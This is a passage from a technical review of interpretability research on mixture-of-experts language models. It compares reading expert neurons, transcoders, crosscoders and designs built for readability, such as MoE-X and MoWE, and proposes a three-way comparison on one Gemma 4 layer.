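The shared expert's influence weakens the case for reading Gemma 4's neurons directly. The shared expert is the part of the layer most like a dense layer, and its neurons were largely polysemantic in two Qwen MoE models whose graphs Shabalin and Piotrowski inspected by hand. For Gemma 4, they report a match rate of only 0.9% in the phrase test for a second group of neurons, apparently those of the shared expert. The shared expert has 27% of the neurons that run on a token, so its influence is large for its size, though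 they caution that the way attribution graphs assign influence might exaggerate it.

### Features that span neurons or experts

Shabalin and Piotrowski inspected a handful of graphs by hand and noticed that when one routed expert dominates a layer, its active neurons often have similar themes. They suspect that an expert may represent one feature with a combination of several neurons. If so, reading the neurons one at a time would give several overlapping descriptions and miss the more specific feature they represent together. A transcoder could represent that combination with a single latent, as one did for the word "red" in Gemma 3 4B.

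Computation can also cross the boundaries between experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for neurons that matter for particular kinds of text, including mathematics, medicine, code and Chinese. They gave neuron $j$ of expert $e$ the score

$$I_{ej} = \|w_{ej}\|\,\sqrt{\sum_t \left(p_e(t)\,a_{ej}(t)\right)^2},$$

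where $w_{ej}$ is the neuron's output direction, $a_{ej}$ its activation and $p_e$ the router weight. The sum runs over tokens $t$, and tokens on which the expert doesn't run add nothing.

In each of six models, Zhou and colleagues selected the top 6.25% of the routed neurons in every layer for each kind of text. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58 to 74% of their selected neurons, and samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24%. Random sets would share about 6%. The choice of experts explains only part of the overlap. When they kept the number of selected neurons in each expert fixed, the overlap was still 22 to 40 percentage points higher than a random choice of neurons would give.

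A minority of the experts is used most for each kind of text, but those experts are also used for other kinds. For a given kind of text, 13 to 23% of the experts held 66 to 83% of the neurons selected for that kind alone. A label for a whole expert therefore leaves out differences among its neurons, and a list of the neurons for mathematics has to draw from several experts.

These results favour neurons over whole experts as the unit of description. They don't show that the model splits any single feature across experts, because "mathematics" covers many features, and each could have its own neuron. Zhou and colleagues also found that post-training hardly changes the ranking of neurons by importance, with correlations of about 0.997 between successive checkpoints. Descriptions of a base model's neurons might therefore remain useful for its chat version, although a neuron's meaning could change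 even if its importance doesn't.

Causal tracing tests one expert's effect more directly. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) used prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in". They added noise to the subject of the prompt, which reduces the margin by which the model scores the right answer (Virginia) above a wrong one (Milan). They then restored the original output of one MoE layer, or only one expert's part of it, and measured how much of the margin came back.

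In Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring layer 44 raised the logit difference between the two answers by an average of 0.90. One recurring expert accounted for 0.46, or 51% of the layer's effect, and exceeded the other active experts by 0.40. In Mixtral, restoring layer 19 raised the difference by 0.46, but the chosen expert raised it by only 0.10, less than the other active experts did. The two experts selected by the router still outperformed randomly sampled pairs by an average of 0.30.

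The relevant unit in Mixtral therefore seems to be the pair of experts. Even in Qwen3, half of the effect came from outside the most important expert. This is a problem for explanations that name a single expert, but less so for circuits built from neurons, which can include neurons from several experts. The experiment covers only two models, holds the routing fixed and changes only the last token of the prompt.

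To compare the features of MoE and dense models, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained a five-layer model of each kind on the same billion tokens. They then trained a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder whose latents reconstruct the activations of both models at once. Each latent has one decoder direction per model, and these directions' relative lengths show whether the latent belongs mainly to one model.

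By this measure, 910 latents belonged only to the MoE, 3,226 only to the dense model and 18,940 to both. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that MoEs learn more specialised features, but the evidence for this is weak. The MoE-only latents were active more often than the shared ones, whereas specialised features would normally be active less often. The researchers also didn't examine what any of the latents respond to.

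The count of shared latents is also uncertain. Many of them had decoder directions with low or even negative similarity between the two models, which the researchers take as a sign that the latents might not really be shared. But separately trained models have no reason to use the same direction for the same feature, so low similarity doesn't show whether a latent is shared. The crosscoder reads the layers' outputs, so it can't show whether the neurons inside the experts are readable.

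### Models built to have readable units

Some researchers have instead changed the model to make its own neurons easier to interpret. In MoE-X, Yang and colleagues used ReLU in the experts, so most of their neurons output exactly zero, and changed the router to favor experts estimated to have few active neurons. The router estimates this number from the mean and spread of each expert's weights, which avoids running every expert.

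The table gives chess results for models with the same number of active parameters. Coverage is the average F1 of the best unit for each property of the position, and reconstruction measures how well the units together recover the position.

| Model | Validation loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, GeGLU | 0.209 | 0.255 | 0.394 |
| Ordinary MoE | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
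| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The ordinary MoE accounts for nearly all of the gain in coverage over the dense GELU model. The further gain in reconstruction comes mostly from ReLU, which reached 0.829 without the new router and cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166. The gated model had the lowest loss in the table but the least readable units. Experts in current models are gated, so they may be less readable than the ungated experts in this test.

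On ordinary text, the small version of MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 18.4 for a standard MoE of the same size and 22.8 for GPT-2 small, which has fewer active parameters. A language model described the small version's neurons about as accurately as it described sparse autoencoder latents for GPT-2 small, and it described the medium version's neurons more accurately. The study didn't include transcoders.

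In an ordinary MoE, every selected expert can write to every entry of the layer's output, so the experts' contributions overlap. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) describe a design called MoWE, in which each expert reads the whole input but writes only to its own part of the output. The language models they trained have 768 experts, one for each of the output's 768 entries, and each expert has eight SwiGLU neurons. The router selects 38 experts per token, so at most 38 entries of the layer's output are nonzero.

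A language model described each output entry using the passages where that entry's value was largest. The readability score reflects how well the description fits new passages for that entry, compared with descriptions of other entries. MoWE scored 0.523, a dense model 0.375 and an ordinary MoE 0.268. A sparse autoencoder trained on the dense model's layer outputs scored 0.489, so MoWE's own output entries were about as readable as learned latents. The ordinary MoE's low score doesn't contradict Herbst and colleagues' results, because it is for the entries of the summed output, not the neurons inside the experts.

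Readable entries also made the model easier to steer. Mankash and colleagues used 15 of MoWE's output entries to detect hazardous requests and added a stored pattern of seven entries whenever the detector fired. The model then began a refusal on 99 of 100 hazardous requests, but also on nine of 100 harmless ones. With the same method, the dense model refused two hazardous requests and no harmless ones.

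MoWE is more readable than the ordinary MoE but less accurate. Its loss was 2.417, slightly better than the dense model's 2.452 but much worse than the ordinary MoE's 2.22. Its perplexity was about 22% higher than that of the ordinary MoE, which used 3.3% more computation per token. The entries are also separate only in one layer's output, since later layers can mix them again.

Neither design helps people understand a model that already exists. Even the chess version of MoE-X, which started from a dense model's weights, needed further training that produced a different model.

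### A three-way test on one layer

For existing MoE models, the useful comparison is between the experts' own neurons, an expert-indexed transcoder, and one wide transcoder trained on the summed output, all on the same layer. None of the studies described so far makes this comparison. Herbst and colleagues did not use the neurons to replace the layer, and neither study of MoE transcoders reported KL divergence.

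Block 15 of Gemma 4 would be a sensible place for the test, since expert-indexed transcoders have already been tried there. Each method could use 32 active units per token. All three should leave the shared expert unchanged, because its errors could otherwise hide the differences between the methods. Each expert-indexed bank and the wide transcoder should train on the same text, with the same total number of latents.

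The neurons need no training, but the method for choosing the 32 strongest matters. Ranking by activation alone would ignore the router. If two neurons have equally long output directions, an activation of 6 in an expert with a router weight of 0.05 contributes half as much as an activation of 2 in an expert with a weight of 0.3. For one token, the natural method is to rank all 5,632 routed neurons that run by the size of their contribution to the output, $p_e\,|a_{ej}|\,\|w_{ej}\|$.

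The researchers would then put each replacement into the model and measure the FVU of the summed output and the KL of the predictions. All three methods should get the same kind of learned correction, trained with the same KL term. In the dense comparison, only the pruned neurons had this advantage, so their lower KL was hard to interpret. Equal sparsity also doesn't mean equal size, since 32 gated neurons have as many weights as 48 latents. A second run with 48 latents would show whether this difference matters.

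If the neurons match both transcoders on KL and are worse only on FVU, as corrected neurons were in dense models, the transcoders' extra accuracy probably has little effect on the model's predictions at that layer. If the expert-indexed transcoder has clearly lower KL than the neurons, its latents probably capture combinations of neurons that the model uses. The two-word phrase test is also worth running on all three, because a set of units can predict the next token well on average and still have no unit for a rare phrase.
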